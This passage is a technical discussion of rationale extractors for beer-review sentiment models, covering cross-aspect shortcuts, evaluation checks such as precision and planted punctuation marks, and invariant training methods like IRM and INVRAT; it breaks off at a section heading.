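Lei and colleagues built the decorrelated subset because they expected such strong correlations to confuse the model. For each aspect, they fitted a linear regression that predicts its rating from the other four. They then selected the reviews with the largest prediction errors until the correlation between aspect ratings in the selection rose sharply. This tends to drop a review that gives four stars for everything, which is easy to predict, and keep one that gives five stars for smell and two for everything else. Each aspect has its own subset of 80,000 to 90,000 reviews, which is 5% to 6% of the collection.

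Even this drastic filter leaves some correlation. Suppose that a rating has a correlation of 0.635 with the value predicted from the other ratings. The prediction then accounts for $0.635^2$, or 40%, of the variance, and the error for the other 60%. If the errors follow a normal distribution, keeping the 5% of reviews with the largest errors multiplies the error variance by about 5.6. The correlation falls to

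$$\sqrt{\frac{0.40}{0.40 + 5.6 \times 0.60}} \approx 0.33.$$

Starting from 0.791, the same calculation gives 0.48. This is only a crude estimate because star ratings aren't normally distributed, but it is close to what Lei and colleagues found for taste, whose correlation with the overall rating was still above 50% after filtering.

Filtering discards about 95% of the reviews. In many of those that remain, one aspect is much better or worse than the others would suggest. Others probably have careless ratings, which are also hard to predict. An extractor that selects the right text in these unusual reviews may still select the wrong text in ordinary ones. The filter also needs ratings for the other aspects, but many datasets have only one label per text, even though the text may cover several topics that correlate with that label. Plyler and colleagues treat each beer aspect separately to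 imitate that situation.

### Precision beside accuracy

Plyler and colleagues also trained the same extractor, an RNP model with transformer networks that selected 10% of the words, on both versions of the data. Both versions had the same number of training reviews for each aspect, so the amount of data cannot explain the differences in the results. The table gives percentages averaged over six runs. They measured accuracy on the validation reviews and precision on the reviews with human marks.

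| Target aspect | Accuracy, correlated | Precision, correlated | Accuracy, decorrelated | Precision, decorrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 76.4 | 56.3 | 81.3 | 86.9 |
| Smell | 79.5 | 45.4 | 78.0 | 79.7 |
| Palate | 82.7 | 35.0 | 68.6 | 46.4 |

For smell, the two models are about equally accurate, but the one trained on correlated reviews selects more than half of its words from outside the smell text. For palate, choosing the more accurate model would even mean choosing the wrong one, since accuracy is 14 points higher on the correlated reviews while precision is 11 points lower. One would expect this if off-aspect text helps to predict the label. The RNP model that Chang and colleagues trained for appearance, whose precision is below chance, is another example.

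Precision varies widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 16 points for smell on the correlated reviews and 29 points for palate on the decorrelated ones. Plyler and colleagues attribute the largest deviations to runs in which the extractor learned almost nothing useful, and they saw such runs when they changed only the random seed. Good precision in one trained model therefore doesn't show that the method is reliable, and a model trained with the same settings but another seed needs its own check.

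Accuracy should be measured on a validation set with reasonable numbers of both positive and negative labels. The annotated beer reviews are unsuitable because so few are negative. For appearance, a model that always predicts "positive" would be right on 98.6% of them.

### Which aspect the selected words come from

When precision is low, the sentence labels in BeerAdvocate can show what the extractor selected instead. Each non-target aspect's share is the number of selected words in sentences about that aspect, divided by the total number of selected words. The off-aspect share is the sum of these shares. If a sentence covers several aspects including the target, its selected words count as correct, as they do for precision. If it covers several aspects but not the target, its selected words can be divided equally among them.

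The following counts are invented. A 120-word review has a positive smell label. A smell model selects 12 of the words and correctly predicts "positive".

| Text about | Words in the review | Selected words | Share of the review | Share of the rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 22 | 0 | 18% | 0% |
| Smell | 20 | 3 | 17% | 25% |
| Palate | 14 | 0 | 12% | 0% |
| Taste | 38 | 6 | 32% | 50% |
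| Overall verdict | 18 | 2 | 15% | 17% |
| None of these | 8 | 1 | 7% | 8% |

Precision is 3/12, or 25%, and the off-aspect share is 8/12, or 67%. Words picked at random would have a higher off-aspect share, 77%, because 92 of the 120 words in the review are about other aspects. The taste share is more informative, because taste makes up 32% of the review but 50% of the rationale. The extractor appears to favour taste text as well as smell text, and to avoid appearance and palate.

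One review is not enough to establish this. Twelve words chosen at random would include at least six about taste roughly one time in seven, and such a result is even more likely by chance when the extractor selects whole phrases. The developer should add up the counts over all annotated reviews and check whether taste's share of the selected words is still higher than its share of the text. If most of the wrong selections belong to no aspect, such as dashes and full stops, the extractor is more likely to be passing a code to the predictor, which filtering the ratings would not remove.

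Selecting taste words also doesn't prove that the predictor depends on them. Running the predictor on parts of the rationale can test this. If it gives "positive" a probability of 92% for all 12 words, 90% for the six taste words alone and 55% for the three smell words alone, the prediction depends mostly on taste, and the smell words add little. If the numbers for taste and smell were reversed, the taste words would have little effect on the prediction, and a stricter length limit might be enough to remove them. These results are only approximate, because the predictor wasn't trained on fragments this short.

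Calculating the off-aspect share after every epoch, as well as at the end of training, would reveal patterns such as RNP's early tendency to select the overall verdict in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*. In one of the paper's examples, the reviewer finds the mouthfeel of a stout thick and chewy, as it should be, but would prefer it smoother. In the overall verdict, the reviewer calls the beer a very good example of its style. An RNP model trained on palate selected the verdict, which is more clearly positive than the palate sentence.

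An early preference for off-aspect text can disappear with more training. Lei and colleagues, who used decorrelated reviews, also saw low precision for smell in the first epochs, but it rose to a high level within a few more. A high share of off-aspect text is therefore more worrying if it persists than if it appears only early in training. However, annotated reviews used to decide when to stop training no longer give an independent measure of the final model. Lei and colleagues chose the epoch by the training objective on validation reviews and kept the annotations for testing. A developer with about 1,000 annotated reviews could also use half to decide when to stop and the other half for testing.

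### Reviews in which the aspects disagree

Accuracy is more informative on reviews where the target label differs from the label of the suspected aspect. This check needs only the ratings, so a developer can run it on thousands of reviews without annotations. To illustrate, suppose the brand example also has a taste label that matches the taste text with probability 0.9, just as the smell label matches the smell text. We can then compare two models that predict the smell label, one reading only the smell sentence and the other only the taste sentence.

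| Reviews | Share of all reviews | Accuracy of the smell reader | Accuracy of the taste reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 90.0% | 75.6% |
| Smell and taste labels agree | 70.5% | 96.5% | 96.5% |
| Smell and taste labels disagree | 29.5% | 74.4% | 25.6% |

Where the labels agree, nobody could tell the two models apart by their accuracy. Where they disagree, the gap is almost 49 points.

The smell reader is also less accurate on these reviews, although it reads the right sentences. In half of them, the smell and taste sentences have the same sentiment, and the labels differ only because one label does not match its text. Choosing reviews whose labels disagree therefore also selects noisy labels. A drop in accuracy is not by itself evidence of a shortcut, but accuracy below 50% is strong evidence, because the model then follows the other aspect more often than the target. If accuracy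 drops but stays above 50%, the result is hard to interpret without another model for comparison.

The choice of reviews also matters. Chang and colleagues took their validation reviews from the half of the data in which a regression on the other aspects predicted the target rating worst. Their RNP model for appearance reached 77.7% accuracy on such reviews, despite its low precision. Keeping half of the data is a mild filter, and many of the remaining reviews may still have the same binary label for every aspect. Requiring opposite labels is stricter but leaves fewer reviews.

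This check can miss a model that relies on the overall verdict, which may do fairly well even where smell and taste disagree because the verdict reflects both. To catch this, the developer needs a separate set of reviews in which the smell and overall ratings have opposite labels. Such reviews will be scarcer for some aspects than for others, and there may be very few for taste, which correlates most strongly with the overall rating.

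### Guessing the aspect from the rationale

People can also judge the selected text directly. Chang and colleagues held out 400 reviews for each of three aspects and recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each worker saw one review with everything except the rationale blocked out and guessed which aspect the text was about. The score is the share of correct guesses. An extractor that selects palate text for a smell rating should get a low score, because a worker who reads "nice and crisp, medium body" will not answer "smell". They repeated the test with rationales of 10, 20 and 30 words.

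The test needs no marks on the reviews and can use reviews from any source. It also measures whether a reader who sees only the rationale understands what it refers to, which precision cannot measure. A rationale made up of "nice", "really" and "good" from the smell sentence would have perfect precision, but no worker could name the aspect from those words.

The test can mislead because the text can give away or hide the aspect for reasons unrelated to the quality of the rationale. Many reviewers put "a:", "s:", "t:" and "m:" in front of their comments on appearance, smell, taste and mouthfeel. If an extractor includes "s:", the worker can identify the aspect even when the other words are uninformative. Conversely, the palate sentence in the gueuze review mentions the aroma, so a worker may well answer "smell". It would be sensible to remove the headings first and also give the workers some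 human-marked sentences, to measure how often people guess correctly when the text is right.

A single percentage also hides which wrong aspects the workers guessed. If the guesses for a smell model are 50% smell, 10% appearance and 40% palate, the developer knows to check whether the extractor relies on palate text. The possible answers should include taste and the overall verdict, since otherwise a worker who recognises taste text has to choose a wrong aspect. Like precision, the test covers only the selected text and cannot show how the predictor uses it.

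### Planting a known shortcut

In natural reviews, it is hard to prove that a particular correlation misled the extractor. Researchers therefore also plant a correlation of known strength and count how often the extractor falls for it. Chang and colleagues introduced this test for rationale extractors with film reviews from IMDB. They put a comma or a full stop at the start of each sentence, and the choice depended on the label. The punctuation test in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*, called Beer-Biased, adapts this design to beer reviews, with a mark only before the first sentence. If $Y=1$ is a positive label and $\alpha$ is the strength of the shortcut, then

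$$P(\text{comma} \mid Y=1) = P(\text{full stop} \mid Y=0) = \alpha,$$

$$P(\text{full stop} \mid Y=1) = P(\text{comma} \mid Y=0) = 1-\alpha.$$

With equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, a model that reads only this mark predicts the label correctly with probability $\alpha$. The mark is uninformative at $\alpha = 0.5$ and determines the label at $\alpha = 1$. In Beer-Biased the correct text always predicts the label better than the mark does, so choosing the mark over that text is a mistake even by the MMI criterion.

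The extractors in this experiment select a whole sentence, so the researchers counted how often the extractors selected the first sentence, which contains the mark but hardly ever the correct text. All results in the table are percentages. The rows without a mark come from ordinary training, for which the paper reports no first-sentence rate.

| Aspect | Strength | RNP accuracy | RNP F1 | RNP selects first sentence | A2R F1 | A2R selects first sentence |
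|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smell | no mark | 84.2 | 65.9 | – | 70.0 | – |
| | 70 | 84.7 | 63.4 | 12.6 | 69.0 | 12.2 |
| | 75 | 84.4 | 52.3 | 25.3 | 60.5 | 20.9 |
| | 80 | 83.3 | 3.4 | 99.9 | 53.2 | 29.8 |
| Palate | no mark | 83.8 | 51.0 | – | 58.0 | – |
| | 70 | 83.9 | 47.3 | 24.3 | 50.1 | 18.8 |
| | 75 | 80.0 | 0.6 | 100.0 | 47.9 | 22.0 |
| | 80 | 82.0 | 0.6 | 100.0 | 43.5 | 29.6 |

RNP's F1 for smell falls by more than 60 points from no mark to the strongest mark, while its accuracy falls by less than one point. At a strength of 70%, its selections for smell look almost unaffected, but at 80% it selects hardly any smell text. Testing at only one strength could give either impression, so several are needed. A2R, the variant with a second predictor that reads the whole review, declines more gradually, but it still selects the first sentence in almost 30% of reviews at the highest strength.

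How often an extractor selects the first sentence is an indirect measure of its reliance on the mark, because it may select that sentence for its text about appearance. Without a rate for ordinary training, we cannot tell how much of the 12.6% for smell at the lowest strength is due to the mark. Planting marks at $\alpha = 0.5$ would provide a comparison, because every review would then have a mark with no predictive value.

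If the extractor selects single words, the developer can count how many of the planted marks it selects. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023) do this in *Towards Trustworthy Explanation* at a strength of 80%. RNP's rationales included 97.4% of the planted marks for smell but only 55.7% for palate, whereas in Beer-Biased the palate model was the first to fail. The results evidently depend on how the extractor selects text as well as on the aspect.

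Another option is to test the extractor on data in which the shortcut's correlation with the label has changed. In their IMDB experiment, Chang and colleagues matched the planted punctuation mark to the label in 90% of one half of the training reviews and 70% of the other. In the test reviews, the rates were 10% and 30%, so the marks mostly pointed to the wrong label. RNP selected the planted punctuation in 78.2% of the test reviews, and its accuracy was 72.3%, compared with 78.9% on validation reviews in which the marks were uninformative. Test data with the same correlation as the training data would not reveal this drop in accuracy.

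The test isn't equally fair to every method. Chang and colleagues left out the model with a complement predictor, which penalises the extractor when the unselected words still predict the label. The mark would predict the label if left unselected, so the extractor has to select it. The model's design therefore guarantees that it would fail the test, and running the experiment would add nothing.

An extractor that selects planted punctuation has a problem, but one that does not select it may still rely on a sentence about taste, for several reasons. The planted mark is always the same one or two characters in the same place, while taste text varies in wording, length and position. The mark also has no sentiment, so an encoder that already recognises praise and complaints gains little from it, but the same encoder can use a taste sentence as easily as a smell sentence. A penalty on scattered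 words discourages selecting an isolated comma but not a complete sentence. Finally, the experimenter chooses the mark from the label alone, whereas taste and smell text are related through the quality of the brand, so a method could learn to remove the first kind of dependence and miss the second.

The developer could imitate the correlation more closely by replacing the taste sentence in each review with one from another review, chosen so that its sentiment matches the smell label in, say, 75% of cases. The strength of the shortcut would again be known, and the planted text would be as fluent as the rest. This requires knowing which sentences are about taste in many more reviews than the annotated ones.

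### Checks without annotated reviews

Two of the tests above, comparing accuracy where ratings disagree and planting marks, work without human annotations. The attacker from A2I can also search for words that flip the predictor's output. Another check uses a separate predictor trained on full reviews. Liu and colleagues used one to show that randomly selected words contained little sentiment. If this predictor does much worse on an extractor's rationales than the extractor's own predictor, the rationales may contain a code. This check would not expose a cross-aspect shortcut, because a predictor trained on full reviews can also use the taste sentence.

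Language models can propose shortcuts that the developer has not thought of. In *UNMASK* (2026), a language model reads small batches of training texts without their labels and suggests recurring surface patterns that the task does not logically require. For each pattern, it writes a description, a short justification and a true-or-false expression that a program can run on any text. To check an extractor, one could run these expressions on its rationales and see which patterns are much more common with one label than with the other. This seems well suited to finding dashes, headings and stock phrases. It seems less suited to finding opinions about taste, which have no fixed form, although a search for words like "taste" and "finish" would find some of them.

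To calculate an off-aspect share, a language model would have to label each sentence by aspect. Research on other kinds of text suggests that this is feasible but that the labels need checking. In *Identifying Aspects in Peer Reviews* (2025), three people judged a language model's aspect labels for 1,852 sentences from 100 reviews of scientific papers, and accepted 85%, 90% and 98% of them. Agreement between the three declined as they worked through the questionnaire, so some of the later answers may be careless. People who only have to accept or reject a label may also accept some that they would not have chosen themselves.

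Results for restaurant reviews are less encouraging, though the task was harder. In *Do we still need Human Annotators?*, Hellwig and Kruschwitz (2025) had language models identify the aspects in a text and the sentiment towards each. With 40 examples in the prompt, the models reached an F1 of 66.0%, compared with 72.8% for a model fine-tuned on labelled data. When they also had to identify the words that express the opinion, their F1 was 52.5%, compared with 60.4% for a fine-tuned model. Deciding what a whole sentence is about should be easier, and newer models may do better.

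General remarks are likely to be the hardest to label, for both people and models. *A Retail-Corpus for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two annotators of shop reviews agreed more on specific aspects such as price and service than on broad categories such as "store" and "general". Often they agreed on most aspects, but one added another, such as "general". In beer reviews, this difficulty affects the overall verdict, which RNP also often selected early in training. A developer should therefore report the share for the overall verdict separately from the shares for taste, palate and appearance.

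Labelling errors also distort the off-aspect share in a predictable way. Let $q$ be the true share. Suppose the language model labels target text as off-aspect with probability $a$, and off-aspect text as target text with probability $b$. Leaving aside words that belong to no aspect, the measured share is

$$q(1-b) + (1-q)a.$$

With both error rates at 10%, an extractor with a true share of 5% has a measured share of 14%, while one with a true share of 50% is still measured at 50%. Labels of this quality can identify a badly misled extractor, but they nearly triple the measured share for a good one. Subtracting $a$ from the measured share and dividing the result by $1-a-b$ corrects for this. Comparing the model's labels with a few hundred hand-labelled sentences gives estimates of both error rates. These sentences should come from the rationales of the extractor under test, because the sentences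 it selects may be harder to label than average.

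## Training for invariance across environments

A cross-aspect shortcut usually works better for some reviews than for others. Palate text predicts the smell rating well if a brewery's beers are good or bad in every respect, but poorly if they smell better than they feel in the mouth. Pooling all the reviews hides this difference. A developer can instead separate them into groups, called environments, and train the extractor to avoid text whose relation to the label changes between groups.

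### Invariant risk minimization

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, illustrate the principle with pictures of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand on grass and most of the camels on sand, so a classifier can reach a low training error using only the background, but it then misclassifies a cow on a beach. Suppose the pictures come from two countries, and cows stand on grass in 80% of the cow pictures from one country and 90% from the other. The background's relation to the label differs between the countries, while a cow's shape identifies it equally well in both.

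They also give an example with three numerical variables:

$$X_1 \leftarrow \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2), \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2), \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + \mathcal{N}(0,1).$$

The task is to predict $Y$. $X_1$ is a cause of $Y$ and $X_2$ is an effect of it. The environments differ only in $\sigma^2$, and a linear regression fitted separately in each gives these weights:

| Inputs | Weights when $\sigma^2 = 10$ | Weights when $\sigma^2 = 20$ |
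|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $X_2$ only | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 |

Only the regression on $X_1$ has the same weight in both environments. The regression on both inputs predicts better, but it relies almost entirely on $X_2$ and would fail badly if something changed $X_2$ without changing $Y$.

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for a representation $\Phi$ of the input on which a single classifier $w$ is optimal in every training environment at once:

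$$\min_{\Phi, w} \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \text{ for every } e,$$

where $R^e$ is the expected loss in environment $e$. The constraint alone would not be enough, because a representation that discards the whole input is also invariant. The objective therefore asks for a low loss as well.

Each constraint contains an optimisation problem of its own, which makes the objective hard to solve. Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a penalty:

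$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_e \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1} R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2 \right].$$

Here $\Phi$ outputs the prediction itself and $w$ is a multiplier fixed at 1. If a slightly larger or smaller multiplier would lower the loss in some environment, the gradient there is nonzero and the penalty rises. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of invariance relative to accuracy.

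The main test of invariant risk minimization (IRM) uses images of handwritten digits coloured red or green. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) repeated it in *ZIN* with digits whose shape matches the label 75% of the time. The colour matches the label in 80% of the images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of the test images. Ordinary training reached a test accuracy of 14.5%, and IRM reached 66.4%.

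### The gueuze review in two environments

INVRAT, the method that Chang and colleagues propose, applies the same principle to selected words. It keeps the MMI criterion and adds a constraint:

$$\max_{m \in S} I(Y;Z) \quad \text{subject to} \quad Z = m \odot X, \quad Y \perp E \mid Z,$$

where $E$ is the environment. The constraint means that for someone who has read the rationale, knowing the environment does not help to predict the label.

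In the gueuze example, each of the three sentences predicted the smell label with probability 0.9. Chang and colleagues call this case environment 1 and add an environment 2 in which 60% of the smell sentences are positive instead of 50%. Everything else stays the same. Of 1,000 reviews from environment 2, 600 have a positive smell sentence and 400 have a negative one. The label is positive in 540 of the first group and 40 of the second, so there are 580 positive labels and 420 negative ones. The verdict still matches the label with probability 0.9, so it is positive in 522 of the reviews with a positive label and 42 of those with a negative label. When the verdict is positive, the label is now positive with probability $522/564$, or 92.6%.

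The table shows how often each sentence predicts the label correctly, first when the sentence is positive and then when it is negative.

| Sentence | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Smell | 90.0% / 90.0% | 90.0% / 90.0% |
| Overall verdict | 90.0% / 90.0% | 92.6% / 86.7% |
| Palate | 90.0% / 90.0% | 91.2% / 88.3% |

Only the smell sentence satisfies the constraint, so an extractor that may keep one sentence has to choose it.

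If the extractor may keep two sentences, however, these environments no longer prevent INVRAT from selecting the verdict. When the smell sentence and the verdict are both positive, the label is positive with probability 98.8% in both environments, so the pair is as invariant as the smell sentence alone. The pair also has a lower loss, so INVRAT would choose it, just as MMI would.

Invariant training would exclude the verdict only if the environments also differed in how reviewers arrive at it. Suppose the verdict matched the label with probability 0.8 in environment 2. Two positive sentences would then give a positive label with probability 97.3% there, compared with 98.8% in environment 1, so the pair would violate the constraint. Chang and colleagues' causal graph allows such differences, but their numerical example doesn't include any. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that,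 in invariant training generally, a spurious feature can look invariant when the environments do not vary the right factors.

### Three networks and their losses

A neural network cannot check independence directly, so Chang and colleagues rewrite the constraint in terms of entropy:

$$Y \perp E \mid Z \iff H(Y \mid Z, E) = H(Y \mid Z).$$

Extra information cannot increase the uncertainty about the label, so the left-hand entropy is never larger than the right-hand one. The gap is the information about the label that the environment adds to the rationale.

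INVRAT estimates this gap with two predictors. Both read the rationale, but only the environment-aware predictor $f_e$ also receives the environment. The other, $f_i$, is environment-agnostic. Each minimises its own cross-entropy loss $\ell$:

$$\mathcal{L}_i^* = \min_{f_i} \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(Y; f_i(Z))\right], \qquad \mathcal{L}_e^* = \min_{f_e} \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(Y; f_e(Z,E))\right].$$

The extractor $g$ then minimises

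$$\mathcal{L}_i^* + \lambda\, h(\mathcal{L}_i^* - \mathcal{L}_e^*),$$

where $h$ is an increasing function such as $h(t) = t$ or $h(t) = \max(0,t)$. The extractor thus looks for words from which the environment-agnostic predictor can infer the label and to which the environment adds nothing. In practice the three networks take turns, each taking a gradient step while the others stay fixed. New reviews need no environment label, because only the extractor and the environment-agnostic predictor are used after training.

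The penalty works only if the environment-aware predictor is well trained. If it has not learned to use the environment, the two losses are about equal and the extractor is not penalized for using a shortcut.

The gap can also be very small. If the training data is split equally between the two gueuze environments, the gap is 0.0017 bits for the verdict and 0.0004 bits for the palate sentence. The verdict's loss in the pooled data is 0.4673 bits, lower than the smell sentence's 0.4690. MMI would therefore choose the verdict, and INVRAT chooses the smell sentence only if $\lambda$ is greater than about 1. Training noise could easily hide differences of this size, so real environments need to differ more than the two in the example.

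### What the minimax theorem proves

Chang and colleagues also prove that the causal text is the safest choice for unfamiliar data. They consider a predictor trained in one environment and tested in another that an adversary designs. In terms of the gueuze review, the adversary can change how often the smell sentence is positive ($\pi_1$), how the verdict depends on the smell sentence and the label ($\pi_2$), and how the palate sentence depends on the other two ($\pi_3$). It cannot change how the label depends on the smell sentence. The theorem states that, among all combinations of the three sentences, the smell sentence alone solves

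$$\min_Z \max_{\pi_1,\pi_2,\pi_3} \mathcal{L}_{\text{test}}(Z).$$

In the proof, the adversary makes the verdict and the palate sentence unrelated to the label. The smell sentence is then the only source of information, so no predictor can have a loss below $H(Y \mid \text{smell sentence})$. A predictor that reads only the smell sentence reaches this loss, because the sentence's relation to the label is the same as in training. Any other selection has a worst-case loss at least as high.

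The gueuze numbers show what is at stake. The table gives the loss in bits for predictors trained in environment 1.

| Rationale | Test reviews like the training reviews | Verdict no longer related to the label |
|---|---|---|
| Smell sentence | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Overall verdict | 0.47 | 1.74 |
| Both | 0.26 | 0.83 |

Reading both sentences works better than reading the smell sentence alone as long as nothing changes, but it works worse once reviewers write their verdicts differently. The theorem therefore supports using the smell sentence alone only if the developer expects such changes or wants the model to select the right text for its own sake.

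The theorem assumes unlimited data, a sufficiently powerful predictor, training that reaches the global optimum, and the causal graph described earlier, in which the smell text determines the smell label. It does not establish whether INVRAT finds the smell sentence, which depends on the training environments. Those in the gueuze example also allow the pair.

### Splitting the beer reviews by prediction error

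Chang and colleagues suggest brand as a possible environment for beer reviews, since some breweries do better on appearance and others on palate. In their experiments, however, they built the environments from the ratings:

1. Fit a linear regression that predicts the target rating from the ratings of the other aspects, leaving out the overall rating.
2. Rank the reviews by the regression's prediction error.
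3. Sample 5,000 reviews from the quarter with the smallest errors, with equal numbers of positive and negative labels. These are the first training environment.
4. Sample another 5,000 from the next quarter in the same way, as the second training environment.
5. Take 2,000 validation reviews, and 400 more for the test in which people guess the aspect, from the half with the largest errors.

Off-aspect text should predict the label somewhat better in the first environment than in the second. Both environments come from the half of the data where the aspects agree most, so this is a hard test for any extractor.

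Chang and colleagues first tried INVRAT on their film reviews with planted punctuation. The environments were the two halves of the training data, which differed in how strongly the mark was correlated with the label. INVRAT never selected the mark, whereas RNP selected it in 78.24% of test reviews. INVRAT's test accuracy was 87.05%, about 15 points higher than RNP's. The penalty can therefore remove a shortcut completely, but the conditions here were favourable. The environments differed in exactly the shortcut to be removed, and the researchers tuned the settings on validation reviews in which the mark was uninformative. The shortcut was also easy to recognise, a point that *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning* (2020) makes about a similar IRM experiment with punctuation. The paper contrasts punctuation with demographic identity, which a model cannot read from the text so directly.

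On the beer reviews, INVRAT helped most with appearance. With rationales of 10 words, RNP and INVRAT were almost equally accurate, at 75.20% and 75.65%, but RNP's precision was 13.51% and INVRAT's was 49.54%. The next table gives F1 in per cent for all settings and includes the model with a complement predictor.

| Target aspect | Words selected | RNP | Complement predictor | INVRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
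| Appearance | 10 | 8.07 | 9.50 | 29.43 |
| | 20 | 12.31 | 14.47 | 53.48 |
| | 30 | 29.29 | 14.03 | 60.70 |
| Smell | 10 | 20.30 | 32.57 | 32.36 |
| | 20 | 34.25 | 35.81 | 42.62 |
| | 30 | 48.02 | 39.67 | 53.75 |
| Palate | 10 | 21.40 | 10.65 | 24.86 |
| | 20 | 21.60 | 22.63 | 48.00 |
| | 30 | 24.47 | 28.18 | 33.87 |

INVRAT has the best F1 in eight of the nine settings. In the ninth, smell with 10 words, its F1 is level with that of the complement predictor, which has slightly higher precision (48.85% compared with 48.21%) and is almost three points more accurate. INVRAT's lead over the better of the other two models is 20 to 39 points for appearance, but below 7 points for smell at every length. For palate, the lead is 25 points with 20 words and less than 6 with 10 or 30.

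The paper gives one result per setting and no measure of variation between runs. Plyler and colleagues later found that RNP's precision can vary by tens of points between runs, so the smaller leads could be due to chance. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the lead for appearance, which is large at all three lengths.

Even INVRAT's best rationales contain a lot of wrong text. Its precision ranges from 58.03% for appearance with 20 words down to 26.51% for palate with 30 words. INVRAT is more accurate than RNP in all nine settings, but less accurate than the complement predictor in six of them. People guessing the aspect from the rationale did best with INVRAT's selections in every setting.

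### Environments without the other ratings

The method needs ratings for the other aspects to build both the training environments and the validation set. A developer with only smell ratings might hope that an algorithm could find suitable environments in the texts and labels.

Lin and colleagues prove that this is impossible without further assumptions. In their example, a pool of coloured digits contains two equally large environments. The shape matches the label in 75% of the pool and the colour in 85%. There are two ways to get exactly this pool:

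- The shape determines the label and matches it in 75% of both environments, while the colour matches it in 80% of one and 90% of the other.
- The colour determines the label and matches it in 85% of both environments, while the shape matches it in 80% of one and 70% of the other.

The pooled data alone cannot show which case is true, so any algorithm that picks the invariant feature from that data must be wrong in one of the cases.

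EIIL infers environments from the behaviour of an ordinary trained model. In one experiment, its test accuracy was 67.2% when shape was the invariant feature and 17.8% when colour was. IRM, which received the true environments, reached 66.4% and 84.7% respectively.

Methods that infer environments therefore depend on an assumption about which feature is spurious, whether or not they state it. *A Unified Invariant Learning Framework for Graph Classification* (2025), for instance, infers environments with K-means, a clustering algorithm. K-means clusters of beer reviews might follow beer style, review length or the reviewer's vocabulary, and the relation between taste text and the smell label might not differ between them.

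### Environments that depend on the label

Training for invariance can fail even when all the ratings are available. Lin and colleagues propose inferring environments from additional information about each example, such as when or where someone collected it, and derive two conditions for this to work. First, once the invariant features are known, no division of the data based on this information may help predict the label. Second, for every spurious feature, at least one such division must change the feature's relation to the label. The method can reject invariant features if the first condition fails and keep spurious ones if the second fails.

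They warn specifically against information that is a direct cause or a direct effect of the label. The regression error in the beer recipe is the distance between the target rating and the value predicted from the other ratings, so it is partly an effect of the label. Their proof covers divisions from which the label can be recovered exactly. INVRAT's quarters are too coarse for that, but the warning still applies.

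Suppose we divide the reviews in the earlier brand example by whether the smell and taste labels agree, as a crude version of dividing them by prediction error. The smell sentence predicts the smell label much better where the two labels agree than where they disagree, so it no longer looks invariant, even though the way it determines the label hasn't changed. How well the taste sentence predicts the smell label varies even more.

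INVRAT would still prefer the smell sentence here. Knowing the environment lowers the loss by 0.07 bits for the smell sentence and by 0.41 bits for the taste sentence, so the taste sentence gets a much larger penalty. But once $\lambda$ exceeds about 7, INVRAT would prefer a rationale of uninformative words, which has a loss of one bit and no penalty, to the smell sentence, which has a loss of 0.47 bits before the penalty. If raising $\lambda$ lowers both accuracy and precision, the environments may therefore be the cause.

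Brand fits the conditions better if the brewery's reputation affects the smell rating only through what the reviewer writes about the smell. If reviewers add half a star for a famous name, brand directly affects the label and the same problem returns. The reviewer's identity is a poor choice because a generous reviewer may likewise give more stars for the same description.

The quality of the extra information also matters in practice. In another experiment, Lin and colleagues trained models to recognise smiling faces in photographs where smiling correlated with gender. Given one other attribute, such as whether the person looked young, their method had a worst-case test accuracy of 47.6%, the same as ordinary training. With seven attributes, it reached 67.3%. IRM with environments based on gender itself reached 75.0%.

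### Balancing the labels

Chang and colleagues sampled equal numbers of positive and negative reviews within each environment. This is common practice, but it can change which text looks invariant, as happens when we balance the gueuze example the same way.

Environment 1 already has equal numbers of positive and negative labels. Environment 2 has 580 positive and 420 negative labels per 1,000 reviews, so balancing it means keeping a random 420 of the 580 reviews with positive labels. Of the 540 reviews with a positive smell sentence and a positive label, about 391 remain. All 60 reviews with a positive smell sentence and a negative label remain. A positive smell sentence then occurs with a positive label in about 391 of 451 cases, or 86.7%, down from 90%.

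The verdict depends only on the label, so it is positive in 90% of the 420 remaining reviews with a positive label and 10% of the 420 with a negative label. Its accuracy returns to 90%.

| Sentence | Environment 1 | Environment 2 before balancing | Environment 2 after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smell | 90.0% / 90.0% | 90.0% / 90.0% | 86.7% / 92.6% |
| Overall verdict | 90.0% / 90.0% | 92.6% / 86.7% | 90.0% / 90.0% |
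| Palate | 90.0% / 90.0% | 91.2% / 88.3% | 88.3% / 91.2% |

Balancing has swapped the roles of the smell sentence and the verdict. An extractor limited to one sentence would now have to select the verdict to satisfy the invariance constraint.

This is a warning about the procedure and does not refute the beer results. Chang and colleagues split the real reviews by prediction error rather than by how often the smell text is positive. The reversal also happens only if the environments have different shares of positive labels before balancing. If the shares are similar, balancing changes both environments in about the same way and does little harm. The paper does not report these shares.

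A developer can avoid the problem by balancing only the pooled data, using one weight for all positive reviews and another for all negative reviews in both environments. In the gueuze example, the two environments together have 1,080 positive and 920 negative labels per 2,000 reviews, so each positive review gets a weight of $920/1{,}080$, or 0.85. This makes the smell sentence invariant again, since a positive one is right with probability 88.5% in both environments, while a positive verdict is right with probability 88.5% in one and 91.4% in the other.

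Whether balancing within each environment is a mistake also depends on the direction of cause and effect. The calculation assumes that the smell text determines the label. If the reviewer instead chooses the star rating first and then writes a matching smell sentence, the share of positive sentences for a given label stays stable, so equal label shares make the smell sentence look invariant. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about IRM in general, which requires class proportions to stay the same across environments when the label influences the text.

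### Too few environments

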